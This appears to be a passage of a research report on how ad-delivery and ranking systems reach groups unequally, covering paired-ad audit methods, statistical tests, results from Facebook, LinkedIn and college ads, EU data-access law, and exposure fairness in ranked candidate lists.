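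Because the program had assigned gender at random, the gender setting must have caused the difference, but the experiment could not show how. The coaching service might have asked Google to favour men, which Google's rules allowed. Google's system might have predicted that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers might have outbid the service for women, as Google suggested. All three explanations fit the counts, and the researchers could not see the service's targeting or the auction. They pointed out that Google and the service each had enough information to check the other.

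The difference was also hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to simulated men, but the ads were too rare for the overall difference to be statistically significant. Of five experiments that compared the genders, only the one in May that included job sites gave a significant result. Five independent tests at the usual 5% level produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time, but Datta and colleagues corrected for running several tests, and the May result still passed easily.

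To simulate a woman, auditors change one setting on a user profile that has only a short browsing history. A real woman's record may contain years of likes and purchases, and the platform may respond to those instead of the setting. Most platforms also forbid simulated users, and on social networks they are expensive to create because each account may need its own phone number, hardware and believable pattern of activity.

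Researchers still use the method, sometimes with closely matched pairs of simulated users. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs on TikTok for ten days, each made up of a minor and an adult with the same interest, gender and location. Of the 7,095 videos they collected, 1,346 contained some form of advertising. Ads bought through TikTok's own system showed no sign of being matched to the minors' interests, but other promotional videos did. Three pairs can reveal such a pattern but are too few to estimate how common it is.

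### Donated data and ad libraries

Volunteers can share the ads they receive, usually through a browser extension. They are real users who can state their own race, sex and age. But volunteers may not be typical users, and few of them will see any one job ad. If an ad reaches one user in 10,000, probably no one in a panel of 2,000 volunteers will see it. Browser extensions also miss the ads people see on their phones. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) cites a figure of 98.3% for the share of Facebook users who use its phone app.

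Public ad libraries cover far more ads. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a searchable repository of the ads they show. Each entry must include the ad's content, the advertiser, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and the total number of people it reached. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal study of online advertising, describes these repositories as an improvement on earlier ones.

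Public ad repositories still omit most of what an auditor needs to measure skew. If an advertiser targets everyone, Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not require the platform to break the audience down by sex, age or race. It also does not require the platform to disclose the size of the eligible audience, the bids or the predictions. When a platform removes an ad for illegal content or a breach of its rules, the entry must no longer show the content, the advertiser or the payer, so ads removed for being discriminatory are among the hardest to study.

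Some advertising may never enter a repository. The DSA defines an advertisement as content that the platform itself receives money to promote. If an employer pays an influencer to make a video about its vacancies, the video falls outside this definition, and the platform may not know that it is advertising unless the influencer labels it. Solarova and colleagues cite an EU finding that only 20% of influencers consistently label such content.

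Even a better ad library would not show what caused a skew. Suppose an entry showed that 70% of the people who saw a forestry ad were men. The ad's image, a small budget or the mix of people online that day could each explain the figure. To separate these causes, an auditor has to control how the ad runs.

### A paired-ad audit, step by step

Auditors gain that control by buying ads themselves. Ali and colleagues developed the paired-ad audit on Facebook in 2019, six years after Sweeney's study of arrest ads had raised the question of the platform's role. Imana and colleagues adapted it in 2021 to take account of job qualifications. An audit for skew by sex might go as follows:

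1. The auditor picks two real vacancies that need similar qualifications at employers whose staff differ in sex, such as sales jobs at a tool shop and at a florist.
2. The auditor writes plain text for both ads and chooses neutral pictures, so that the employer is the only important difference.
3. The auditor uploads a list with equal numbers of men and women and targets both ads at it. Any option that lets the platform look beyond the list is switched off.
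4. Both ads run at the same time with the same objective and budget. Imana and colleagues spent up to $50 on each ad and ran it for at most a day.
5. The auditor compares the share of men in the two audiences, then repeats the test with new lists, because the platform may have learned from the first run who tends to respond.

Both ads compete with the same advertisers for the same mix of people online. If the tool shop's ad reaches a higher share of men, those conditions alone can't explain the difference, so the platform must have responded differently to the two ads. Competition may still have enlarged the difference.

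The comparison also cancels out any skew that the ads share. If both audiences are 70% male because women cost more to reach, the measured difference is zero, even though fewer women than men see each job ad. Finding no difference doesn't show that women and men had equal access to the ads.

Suitable pairs of ads are hard to find. The test for job ads relies on figures for the sex of each employer's staff, and there is no obvious equivalent for flats. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) noted that there was no method for auditing ads in fields such as insurance, education and health care, and aimed to develop one for education.

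### How voter records reveal race

To infer the race of people who saw ads on Facebook, Ali and colleagues combined viewers' locations with North Carolina's voter files. They uploaded a single audience of 400,000 white voters from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and 400,000 black voters from areas including Charlotte and Greensboro. Only these voters could receive the ads, so the researchers counted a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as black.

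An ad for a job in Charlotte might reach more people there simply because they live nearby, so the researchers also built a list with the regions swapped.

Suppose an ad's audience appears to be 65% black with the original list and 55% black with the swapped one. If the two lists are otherwise alike and the effects of race and location are additive, the average of 60% reflects race, and location accounts for the 5 points on either side. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the average would be 50%, and location alone could explain the result.

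Imana and colleagues used the same technique to infer sex on LinkedIn. They listed men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half, then swapped the sexes. LinkedIn matched only about 12% of the names to accounts. It also hid the location of viewers in any county where two or fewer people had seen the ad. In one set of ads, this left the sex of 31% to 44% of viewers unknown. The researchers reasoned that the missing viewers probably did not distort the comparison, but they could not check this.

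Voter records cover only registered voters, and few US states publish voters' race. The people on the lists also don't know they are part of an experiment.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Two audiences will rarely have exactly the same share of men, even if the platform treats the ads alike. Auditors use a test for a difference in proportions to judge whether a gap is too large to be luck:

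> Z = (share in one audience − share in the other) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the share of men in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. Suppose the tool shop's audience is 55% male and the florist's is 45% male, with 1,500 impressions each. Then p is 0.5, the square root is about 0.0183, and Z is 0.10 ÷ 0.0183, or about 5.5.

If the platform treated both ads alike, Z would lie beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time. Imana and colleagues used that threshold, while Ali and colleagues used the stricter 2.576, which corresponds to 1%. A Z of 5.5 exceeds both. With only 150 impressions for each ad, the same 10-point gap would give a Z of 1.7, below both thresholds, so a small audit that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of equal treatment.

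A large audit has the opposite problem. With 1.5 million impressions for each ad, a gap of 0.2 percentage points gives a Z of about 3.5. Such a gap would almost certainly be real but would matter little to job seekers.

The formula also assumes that observations are independent, like separate coin tosses, but repeated impressions are not. If 500 people see the tool shop's ad three times each, the platform records 1,500 impressions, but the second and third views add little evidence about whom the platform chose. If the florist's ad has the same pattern, the effective sample is closer to 500 people for each ad, and Z falls from 5.5 to about 3.2. With a gap of 5 points instead of 10, Z falls from 2.7 to 1.6, and the result is no longer significant.

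Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by counting people. Imana and colleagues counted impressions in their audit of job ads, and acknowledged that only the platform could verify that the impressions were independent, because only it knew who had seen each ad. Counting people doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same person may see both ads, and early viewers' clicks may influence whom the platform chooses next. Repeating the audit with new lists helps, because a chance result is unlikely to recur in the same direction each time.

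### When auditors have to guess race

Auditors who lack records of people's race can estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines how common a person's surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to give a probability for each race. The auditor then labels the person as black, for example, if their probability of being black passes a threshold.

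Errors in race labels make a skew look smaller. Suppose a target list contains equal numbers of black and white people, and the labels are correct for 80% of each group. One ad's audience is 60% black and the other's is 40% black, a gap of 20 points. The auditor will measure 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% for the first ad and 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% for the second, a gap of only 12 points. At 50% accuracy, the labels would be no better than a coin toss, and the measured gap would be zero.

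In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) prove that, in their model of ad delivery, wrong race labels make a real skew look smaller but don't make one appear where none exists. The model assumes that delivery responds to people's actual race and that labelling errors are unrelated to delivery. These assumptions may not hold in practice, because BISG relies partly on where people live, and a platform's predictions can too.

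Researchers measured BISG's errors on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew. With a threshold of 50%, which Meta also uses in its system for correcting skew, 47% of the people labelled black were white, and 14% of those labelled white were black. With these error rates, an audit would detect only about a third of the true gap between the two groups.

In simulated audits, each ad received about 650 impressions. If a neutral ad's audience was 50% black, an auditor who ignored the labelling errors would miss a skew that lowered the other ad's audience to anywhere between about 46% and 37% black. A threshold of 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled black from 47% to 38%, but a stricter threshold leaves fewer people to target.

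Imana and colleagues propose using the known error rates to estimate how many viewers of each race were mislabeled, then applying the Z test to the corrected totals. In their simulations, this method detected the skews that the ordinary test missed, but it probably also overstates the strength of the evidence. In the 80% example, dividing the measured 12 points by 0.6 recovers the true 20, but it magnifies the random variation in the measurement by the same factor. The proposed test does not account for this larger variation, which the researchers leave to future work. They have not tried the method on real ads, and an auditor would need accurate records from a similar population to estimate the error rates.

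### The missing baseline

A paired-ad audit can show that a tool shop's ad reached 55% men and a florist's 45%, but not which audience is skewed, because that depends on the share of men among the available users. If half were men, both ads were skewed by 5 points, in opposite directions. If 55% were men, only the florist's ad was skewed.

For a job ad, Imana and colleagues define the baseline as the targeted people who are qualified and were online while the ad ran. An outsider can't count that group. Without the count, a paired-ad audit can still compare two ads because they share the same baseline, but it can't measure the skew of either ad on its own.

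An advertiser with a single ad has to choose a baseline. *Into the Unknown* compared its campaign for small-business owners with the state's population, which is half male, because the agency wanted to reach residents in those proportions. This is a reasonable test of whether the agency met its goal, but a weaker test of Google's algorithm, since the people searching for business advice may not have been half male.

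### Cost and obstruction

The 2021 audit of job ads took several months to design and cost nearly $5,000 to run. A study of political ads cost up to $13,000. Platforms keep changing their systems, so auditors have to repeat their tests and pay again each time. *Into the Unknown* reports that such costs discourage organisations from using these methods on their real campaigns.

Auditors can test for discrimination by sex wherever a platform reports the sex of an ad's viewers. For example, the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch repeated the Facebook experiments with European audiences. But the voter-record method for race works only where public records include race, so it can't help ethnic minorities elsewhere.

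Platforms have also obstructed outside research and closed some official sources of data. According to Imana and colleagues (2022), Facebook blocked accounts that researchers used for audits, changed its software in ways that broke their tools, and threatened legal action against people who collected data automatically. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

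### What EU law gives researchers in 2026

The DSA gives researchers a legal right to request data from services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X among the companies covered, and notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. Article 40 provides two kinds of access.

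Researchers have been able to request publicly available data, such as public posts, since 2023. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms refuse requests by arguing that the project doesn't solely concern "systemic risks" in the EU, the broad social harms that the DSA requires them to assess. The data platforms provide can differ from what ordinary users see, and public posts don't show who saw an ad.

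Non-public data could reveal that, but access to it is much newer. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and the application portal opened that October. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that national regulators oversee the process and applicants must disclose their funding, any conflicts of interest and their plans for protecting the data. The first decisions were due in late February 2026.

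Discrimination should qualify as a subject for a researcher's request for platform data. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a September conference that the Act's systemic risks include discrimination. But the researcher must also show that the request is necessary and proportionate, which *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns is difficult for people who don't know what data a platform holds. The 2025 rules require platforms to publish inventories of their data but don't specify which categories they must hand over, so it is unclear whether a researcher could obtain the bids and estimated action rates for a job ad.

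Funding is another obstacle. Funders often expect applicants to have data access already, but researchers without funding may not have the time or legal help to apply for that access.

The DSA also requires these companies to assess their own risks and undergo an independent audit every year. They publish the results, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) notes that there has been little research on how the auditors actually test algorithms. An annual audit therefore doesn't necessarily test for skew.

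### Audits with the platform's help

After their 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues recommended that platforms report more about who sees each ad and offer auditors a discount, improvements that would need only small changes. They also criticised platforms' crude privacy protections. LinkedIn, for instance, refused to give the size of any audience below 300, which made honest research harder. The rule didn't reliably protect anyone, because the researchers could work out the size of a smaller audience by combining targeting criteria and subtracting one estimate from another.

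Their 2022 proposal goes further and would let approved researchers query the model that predicts users' interest. An auditor would submit a job ad with one list of men and one of women. The platform would calculate a score for each person, as it does before an auction, and return the distribution of scores for each list for the auditor to compare. No ad would have to run, so rival bids and the mix of people online could not affect the result.

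Scores can reveal private facts. For example, a high score for an ad about disability insurance suggests that the person or a relative is disabled. The platform would therefore add random noise to meet a standard called differential privacy, so that the results barely depend on any one person. An auditor then needs more people to reach the same confidence. For a test of whether qualified men and women receive similar scores, the researchers calculate that the sample would typically have to be about four times as large, and at most 6.34 times. An audit that needed 3,000 people without noise would need about 12,000 with it.

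The auditor would still need to know the sex or race of the people on the lists, and would have to trust that the platform returned the scores it really uses. The test would also miss any skew from competition, because it stops before the auction. No platform had adopted the proposal when it was published, and building the system would require a platform's cooperation.

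## Do real job, housing and college ads reach groups unequally, and can qualifications explain it?

Ali and colleagues wrote Facebook ads for 11 kinds of work, from janitor and taxi driver to lawyer and artificial intelligence developer. Each ad linked to real vacancies on a job site. They made five versions of each ad, picturing a black man, a black woman, a white man, a white woman or no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same budget and targeted the same list of about 1.8 million North Carolina voters, half black and half white.

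The audience for the lumber ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% black. The researchers present these as their most extreme cases, but the audiences for other jobs were also skewed. The combined audience for the five janitor ads was more than 65% female and more than 75% black. For most pairs of jobs, the audiences differed by more than chance would explain, even after a correction for the number of comparisons.

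Facebook did not report how many of the voters it had matched to accounts, so the available audience may not have been half black. But the lumber and taxi ads targeted the same list at the same time, and the audience was 72% white for the lumber ads and 25% white for the taxi ads.

### Homes to rent and to buy

For housing, the researchers varied whether the home was for rent or for sale and whether the ad suggested a cheap property or a luxurious one. The ads linked to real listings in North Carolina and ran for 12 hours. They reached men and women about equally, but the audience was about 73% black for luxury rentals and about 51% black for cheap houses for sale.

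Facebook does not appear to have steered the luxury rentals towards black users. The researchers also ran a plain ad that linked to Google and had nothing to do with housing, and its audience was about 72% black, similar to that of the luxury rentals. The ad for cheap houses reached a much higher share of white people than either.

MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) summarises the result as ads for houses for sale being shown more often to white users and ads for rentals more often to minorities. This summary fits the ads at the two ends of the range. But the ads also differed in wording and pictures, and Ali and colleagues say they can't tell which feature caused the difference in who saw them.

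They also warn against generalising from their ads to others. Another employer's lumber ad, with a different picture or text, might reach a different audience. The study shows that an employer or landlord who targets everyone can get a very unequal audience, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### The same job at two employers

A platform can argue that unequal delivery is useful. If more men than women can do lumber work, or want to, showing the ad mostly to men saves the employer money and spares other people an irrelevant ad. US employment law lets an advertiser prefer people with qualifications the job really requires, and Imana and colleagues expected platforms to use this defence. According to MIT Technology Review, Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on both the 2019 study and the 2021 audit, returned to the subject because the burden of proof is higher for job discrimination.

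Lumber and cashier jobs require different abilities, so comparing their ads can't show whether qualifications explain the unequal reach. The 2021 audit therefore paired ads for the same kind of work at employers with different proportions of men and women on staff. If a platform delivers ads based only on qualifications, women should make up the same share of the audience for both ads in a pair, whatever that share is.

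The auditors ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021. They asked both platforms to find people likely to respond, for example by applying. They then repeated the Facebook tests with reach as the objective, under which Facebook tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The last three columns of the table give the number of runs in which the two ads' audiences differed significantly.

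| Job | Women in each workforce | Facebook, responses | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's 2%, Instacart over 50% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia 19%, Netflix 35% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Car dealerships 17.9%, jewellery shops 62% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The workforce figures are rough. The one for Domino's comes from a British pay report, although the vacancy was in North Carolina. Nvidia's covers all its staff, while Netflix's covers only technical jobs. The figures for the two sales jobs, at Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers, are industry averages rather than counts of each firm's own staff. The workforce figures are still good enough for the test, which depends only on which employer in each pair has more women.

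On Facebook, the ad for the employer with more women reached a higher share of women in every run that sought responses. For the sales jobs, the Z scores were 11 or more, well above the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. If each ad had 3,000 impressions, a score of 11 would mean a gap of about 14 percentage points between the two ads' shares of women.

Choosing reach made the gaps smaller, but seven of the nine runs still showed a significant difference. An employer who chooses reach hasn't asked for the people most likely to click or apply, so Facebook can't defend the remaining differences by saying that it was only giving employers what they had asked for.

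These results make qualifications a poor explanation for the differences on Facebook. The drivers are the clearest case, since delivering pizza and delivering groceries both mostly require being able to drive. The other pairs are less closely matched, because an engineer at a chip designer may need different skills from one at a streaming service, and someone who knows cars may know nothing about jewellery. Still, it would be a coincidence if these differences in skills favoured the employer's existing majority in all three pairs.

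Qualifications might explain part of the skew in the lumber ads if more men than women in North Carolina had done forestry work. The audit's paired ads show only that Facebook's delivery can differ by sex when the requirements are much the same.

### How much the LinkedIn result shows

Eight of the nine LinkedIn runs showed no significant difference. The exception was a pair of sales ads with a Z score of 2.15, just over the threshold. If LinkedIn treated every pair alike, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such result 37% of the time. The auditors also call the direction of this difference unexpected, even though they describe it as more women seeing the jeweller's ad, which is what they had predicted.

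However, the LinkedIn runs were small. For one of the three audiences, Imana and colleagues report about 450 impressions per ad for which they could infer the viewer's sex. Women made up 49% of these for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. This gap of about 5 points is in the same direction as the difference between the two workforces, but with so few impressions it would have had to reach about 6.5 points to be statistically significant.

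The other pairs do not suggest a hidden pattern. In the same audience, women's share differed by less than 1 percentage point between the two engineering ads. For the sales ads, women made up 52% of the audience for the car dealership and 46% for the jeweller, the reverse of the difference between their workforces. LinkedIn probably did not have a skew as large as Facebook's, because these tests would have detected a gap of 14 points, though they could easily have missed one of 3 or 4.

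The contrast between LinkedIn's and Facebook's results suggests that a platform can look for likely applicants without producing a large skew. But the two platforms have different users, data and prediction models, so the contrast doesn't explain why their results differed.

### For-profit and public colleges

The harm with most job ads is missing an opportunity, but some college ads can also harm the people who see them. American for-profit colleges spend heavily on advertising, and *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* cites research finding that their students default on loans more often, and earn less, than comparable students elsewhere. Critics have accused these colleges of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges, compared with 14% at public colleges.

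The audit tested whether Meta's ad delivery repeats this pattern when an advertiser targets black and white people equally. It paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones:

- Strayer University, where 79% of students are black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are.
- American InterContinental University (29%) with Fort Hays State University (2%).
- Monroe College (42%) with Arizona State University (7%).

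All six colleges offered part-time degrees online, so students did not have to live nearby. Each had at least 5,000 students and already advertised on Meta. None was very selective. Monroe admitted 49% of applicants, and the others admitted between 73% and 100%.

The auditors first used plain ads with the same headline and a picture of the campus or the college's logo. Each pair ran for 24 hours, with a budget of $50 per ad, and targeted lists of 15,000 black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina. As in earlier audits, they inferred race from location and then repeated the test with the regions swapped.

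In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of black people than the public college's. The difference was significant in all but one run, which used American InterContinental and Fort Hays, the pair whose student bodies differed least. The test could detect only a skew in the predicted direction, which lowers the threshold for significance, but the results held after correcting for multiple tests.

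The auditors then used the colleges' own ads. The for-profit colleges more often pictured black students and the public colleges more often pictured white students, so the auditors chose one typical ad from each college. The gaps grew, and all three pairs now differed significantly. In one comparison for Strayer and Colorado State, the gap rose from 7 percentage points with the plain ads to 11 with the colleges' own. The 11-point gap includes the effect of the colleges' choice of pictures, so the 7-point gap is better evidence of what Meta's system does with little more than a name and a link.

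A 7-point gap means 70 more black viewers in every 1,000. It is much smaller than the gap between the lumber and taxi ads, as one would expect, since the two college ads looked nearly the same. It is also much smaller than the 72-point difference between the two colleges' student bodies.

The auditors also tested ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. They again used the universities' own ads and paired them with ads for the same three public colleges. The audience for each private university's ad had a higher share of black people, and two of the differences were significant. DeVry's audience was 52% black, compared with 44% for Colorado State.

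Qualifications are an even weaker explanation for college ads than for job ads. In these two pairs, the public college was easier to get into. Colorado State admitted 98% of applicants and DeVry 44%, while Arizona State admitted 73% and Monroe 49%. A lack of qualifications would therefore not explain why the public college's ad reached relatively fewer black people.

The auditors could not rule out that people were more interested in a college they already knew or had family ties to. They reduced this risk by avoiding elite colleges and targeting people in other states. Past marketing may also have created some of this familiarity. If for-profit colleges spent years advertising mainly to black people, Meta could use its records of those campaigns to continue the old pattern, even for a college that had since changed its marketing.

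The direction of these gaps is more reliable than the share of black people in any one audience. In another version of the experiment, the auditors separated black and white voters by state, using Florida and North Carolina. An ad for one for-profit college reached an audience that was 52% black with the first list and 70% black after they swapped the states.

### Job ads in other countries

The audits described so far used American voters. Global Witness, a campaigning organisation based in Britain, ran real job ads on Facebook in the UK in 2021 and in several countries in 2022 and 2023. *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the French and Dutch ads targeted all adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Global Witness asked Facebook to show the ads to the people most likely to click on the link.

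| Where | Job advertised | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Six countries | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| France | Psychologist | 88% women |
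| France | Pilot | About 75% men |

The six countries were France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. The combined figures come from a Global Witness press release, reprinted by the British website Ekklesia, and are often misquoted. The release gives 90.9% only for mechanic ads and 78.6% only for preschool teacher ads. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* applies the first figure to ads for stereotypically male jobs in general and the second to ads for stereotypically female ones. *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, from HRD, a trade magazine for personnel managers, applies the first figure only to mechanics, as the release does.

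The release describes the combined figures as percentages of ads seen by men or women, which presumably means percentages of the audience. It doesn't include the number of viewers or the method used to combine the countries' figures. If Global Witness added all the viewers together, countries with larger audiences would count for more. The organisation provides its full results only on request.

A CNN report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gives two exceptions to the pattern. Women made up only 39% of the audience for a psychologist ad in India, and as much as 45% of the audience for a pilot ad in South Africa. But we can't tell which way either audience was skewed without knowing what share of the available users were women.

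Results from other tests in Europe are consistent with most of Global Witness's. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports that 4,864 men and 386 women saw the researchers' Facebook ad for truck drivers, so the audience was 93% male.

None of these tests controlled for qualifications. More men than women are trained as mechanics, which could explain part of the result. But together with the paired audit from 2021, the tests make it hard to argue that unequal delivery of job ads happens only in the United States. The Dutch human rights institute relied on Global Witness's tests when it ruled against Meta in February 2025.

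### Employers' own ads, and other platforms

Researchers choose which ads to test and may pick jobs with strong stereotypes, so evidence from ads that employers placed themselves is valuable. The law firm Gupta Wessler describes a complaint that its client, Real Women in Trucking, made to the US employment regulator. The complaint alleges, using Meta's own data about numerous job ads, that Meta's system steers ads away from people because of their sex or age. But a complaint presents one side's case, and its examples may not be typical.

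In April 2019, Global Witness found an ad for jobs at Facebook itself in Facebook's Ad Library. Only 3% of the people the ad had reached were 55 or older, although that group made up nearly 20% of Facebook's UK users. As the advertiser, Facebook may have chosen to target younger people, and the figures don't show how much of the gap came from targeting and how much from delivery.

Most of the evidence on job and housing ads predates 2023, when Meta introduced a system to reduce skew in US housing ads. Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads, so the results from 2019 and 2021 don't show how it delivers job and housing ads in the United States today. The system still didn't cover college ads when *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* appeared in 2024.

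The state agency's campaign in *Into the Unknown* is more recent, but it ran on Google Search, didn't advertise jobs and had no matched pair to control for qualifications. The 2021 LinkedIn audit, now more than five years old, still appears to be the only published test of job ads that controlled for qualifications and found little or no skew.

### Can interest explain the rest?

In response to the 2021 audit, a Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept (2021) that the company's system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". The company gave Global Witness nearly the same reply. Two jobs can have identical requirements and still attract different people, so pairing jobs by qualifications doesn't rule out this explanation.

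Musical taste may explain why the country and hip-hop ads reached different audiences. Women might similarly prefer working for Instacart over Domino's, perhaps because they know other women who work at Instacart. Their interest would then partly depend on whom each company had hired before, and an ad system that followed that interest would help keep the two workforces different.

Clicks are some evidence of interest. If men and women see the same ad in similar circumstances and men click twice as often, the ad probably appeals more to men. But people may click only because the picture is striking, and a click doesn't show that they want the job or would accept it. Clicks also come only from people the platform chose to show the ad to.

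Low interest among women probably doesn't explain why Lambrecht and Tucker's science careers ad reached fewer women than men either, since women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it.

Even a real difference in average interest between men and women would justify a less unequal audience than it seems to. Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 women could see an ad for a lumber job, and 3% of the men and 1% of the women would like the job. If a platform could identify those 3,000 men and 1,000 women and showed the ad to all of them and no one else, the audience would be 75% male.

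Now suppose the platform can't tell which people are interested and relies on the average difference in interest between men and women. It shows the ad to 9,000 men and 1,000 women, chosen at random within each sex, so the audience is 90% male. The ad reaches 270 of the interested men and 10 of the interested women. An interested man is nine times as likely to see the ad as an equally interested woman (9% versus 1%), even though men are only three times as likely to want the job.

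In this example, interest alone would justify a 90% male audience only if nine times as many men as women wanted the job. Real systems use many details about each person, so they probably fall somewhere between the two methods. Auditors can't tell where from the totals they receive, because a 90% male audience could come from accurate predictions about individuals or from crude assumptions about their sex.

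Other women's average interest in lumber work is irrelevant to a woman who wants it, and she has little chance to correct the platform's guess about her. Ali and colleagues compare her with a newspaper reader, who can buy a paper aimed at other people if she suspects it has the best job ads. A Facebook user can delete some of the interests Facebook has inferred, but can't remove a prediction that she would not want to work at a lumber yard.

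## How does discrimination arise in search results, recommendations and matching?

A woman may never see the ad for a job she would have applied for, and employers on a recruitment site may never get to her profile. The average vacancy attracts more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025). Software often ranks them, and recruiters typically start at the top. Freelance marketplaces and dating apps also rank profiles.

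Users pay less attention to results further down a list, a pattern called position bias. *Fair ranking* (2022), a review of the research, explains that many researchers therefore treat attention as a limited resource. Moving one person up a list moves someone else down, where they get less attention.

### How a small difference in score costs a lot of attention

Researchers call a person's share of this attention exposure. They give each place in the list a weight for how likely users are to look at it. A group's exposure is the sum of the weights of the places its members hold. A common choice of weight is:

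> weight of a place = 1 ÷ log₂(place + 1)

Suppose a recruiter searches for software engineers and the platform finds five men and five women, whose scores are almost the same.

| Place | Candidate | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.800 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.798 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.796 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Man | 0.794 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Man | 0.792 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.790 | 0.36 |
| 7 | Woman | 0.788 | 0.33 |
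| 8 | Woman | 0.786 | 0.32 |
| 9 | Woman | 0.784 | 0.30 |
| 10 | Woman | 0.782 | 0.29 |

The women's average score is 1.3% lower than the men's (0.786 compared with 0.796), but their exposure is 46% lower (1.60 compared with 2.95). If the groups differed in size, the fair comparison would be average exposure per person.

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives a similar example with three men and three women. Each person's score is the share of employers who would find them suitable, and the women's average is 0.03 lower. Singh and Joachims point out that bias among 3% of employers could account for the whole difference. They put the women's loss of exposure at 30%, though their weights imply that the women get 45% less exposure than the men.

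One definition of a fair ranking requires equal exposure for both groups. Another requires exposure in proportion to the scores, which would give the women in the ten-person list only 1.3% less exposure than the men. No fixed order achieves this exactly. If men and women alternate with a man always first, the women still get 20% less exposure. Singh and Joachims therefore propose varying the order from one search to the next, so that people with nearly equal scores take turns at the top.

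The weights are an assumption about how people read. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) describes how a platform can measure the actual weights by tracking users' eyes or by swapping results and seeing how the responses change. If recruiters in the example looked only at the first five names, the women would get no exposure.

### What goes into the score

Like ad delivery, a candidate search usually starts with retrieval, and the platform scores only the profiles it retrieves. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn's published papers describe a retrieval stage that matches details such as job titles, skills and employment history. This stage can exclude people with incomplete profiles. If women list fewer of their skills than equally experienced men, they will appear in fewer searches.

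LinkedIn's score combines estimates of whether a candidate is qualified and whether they are willing to respond. Recruiters want candidates who reply, but reply rates can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose a man and a woman each have an 80% chance of being suitable, and the platform predicts that he will answer 25% of messages and she will answer 20%. If it multiplies the two estimates, he scores 0.20 and she scores 0.16. She may reply less because recruiters have mostly sent her unsuitable offers.

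Models can also learn from past hires. In 2018 LinkedIn trained its model to favour candidates likely to result in a successful hire (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019, *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*). Like the British medical school's admissions program, such a model can reproduce the bias in earlier decisions.

The platform's earlier rankings also affect its records. Suppose two equally good candidates each appear in 1,000 searches, one always first and the other always tenth. With the weights above, recruiters look at the first candidate 1,000 times and the second about 290 times. If one look in ten leads to a message, the first receives 100 messages and the second 29. A platform that counts messages without adjusting for position will rate the first candidate as more than three times as popular, and the feedback from clicks will keep that candidate on top.

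### Customer ratings on TaskRabbit and Fiverr

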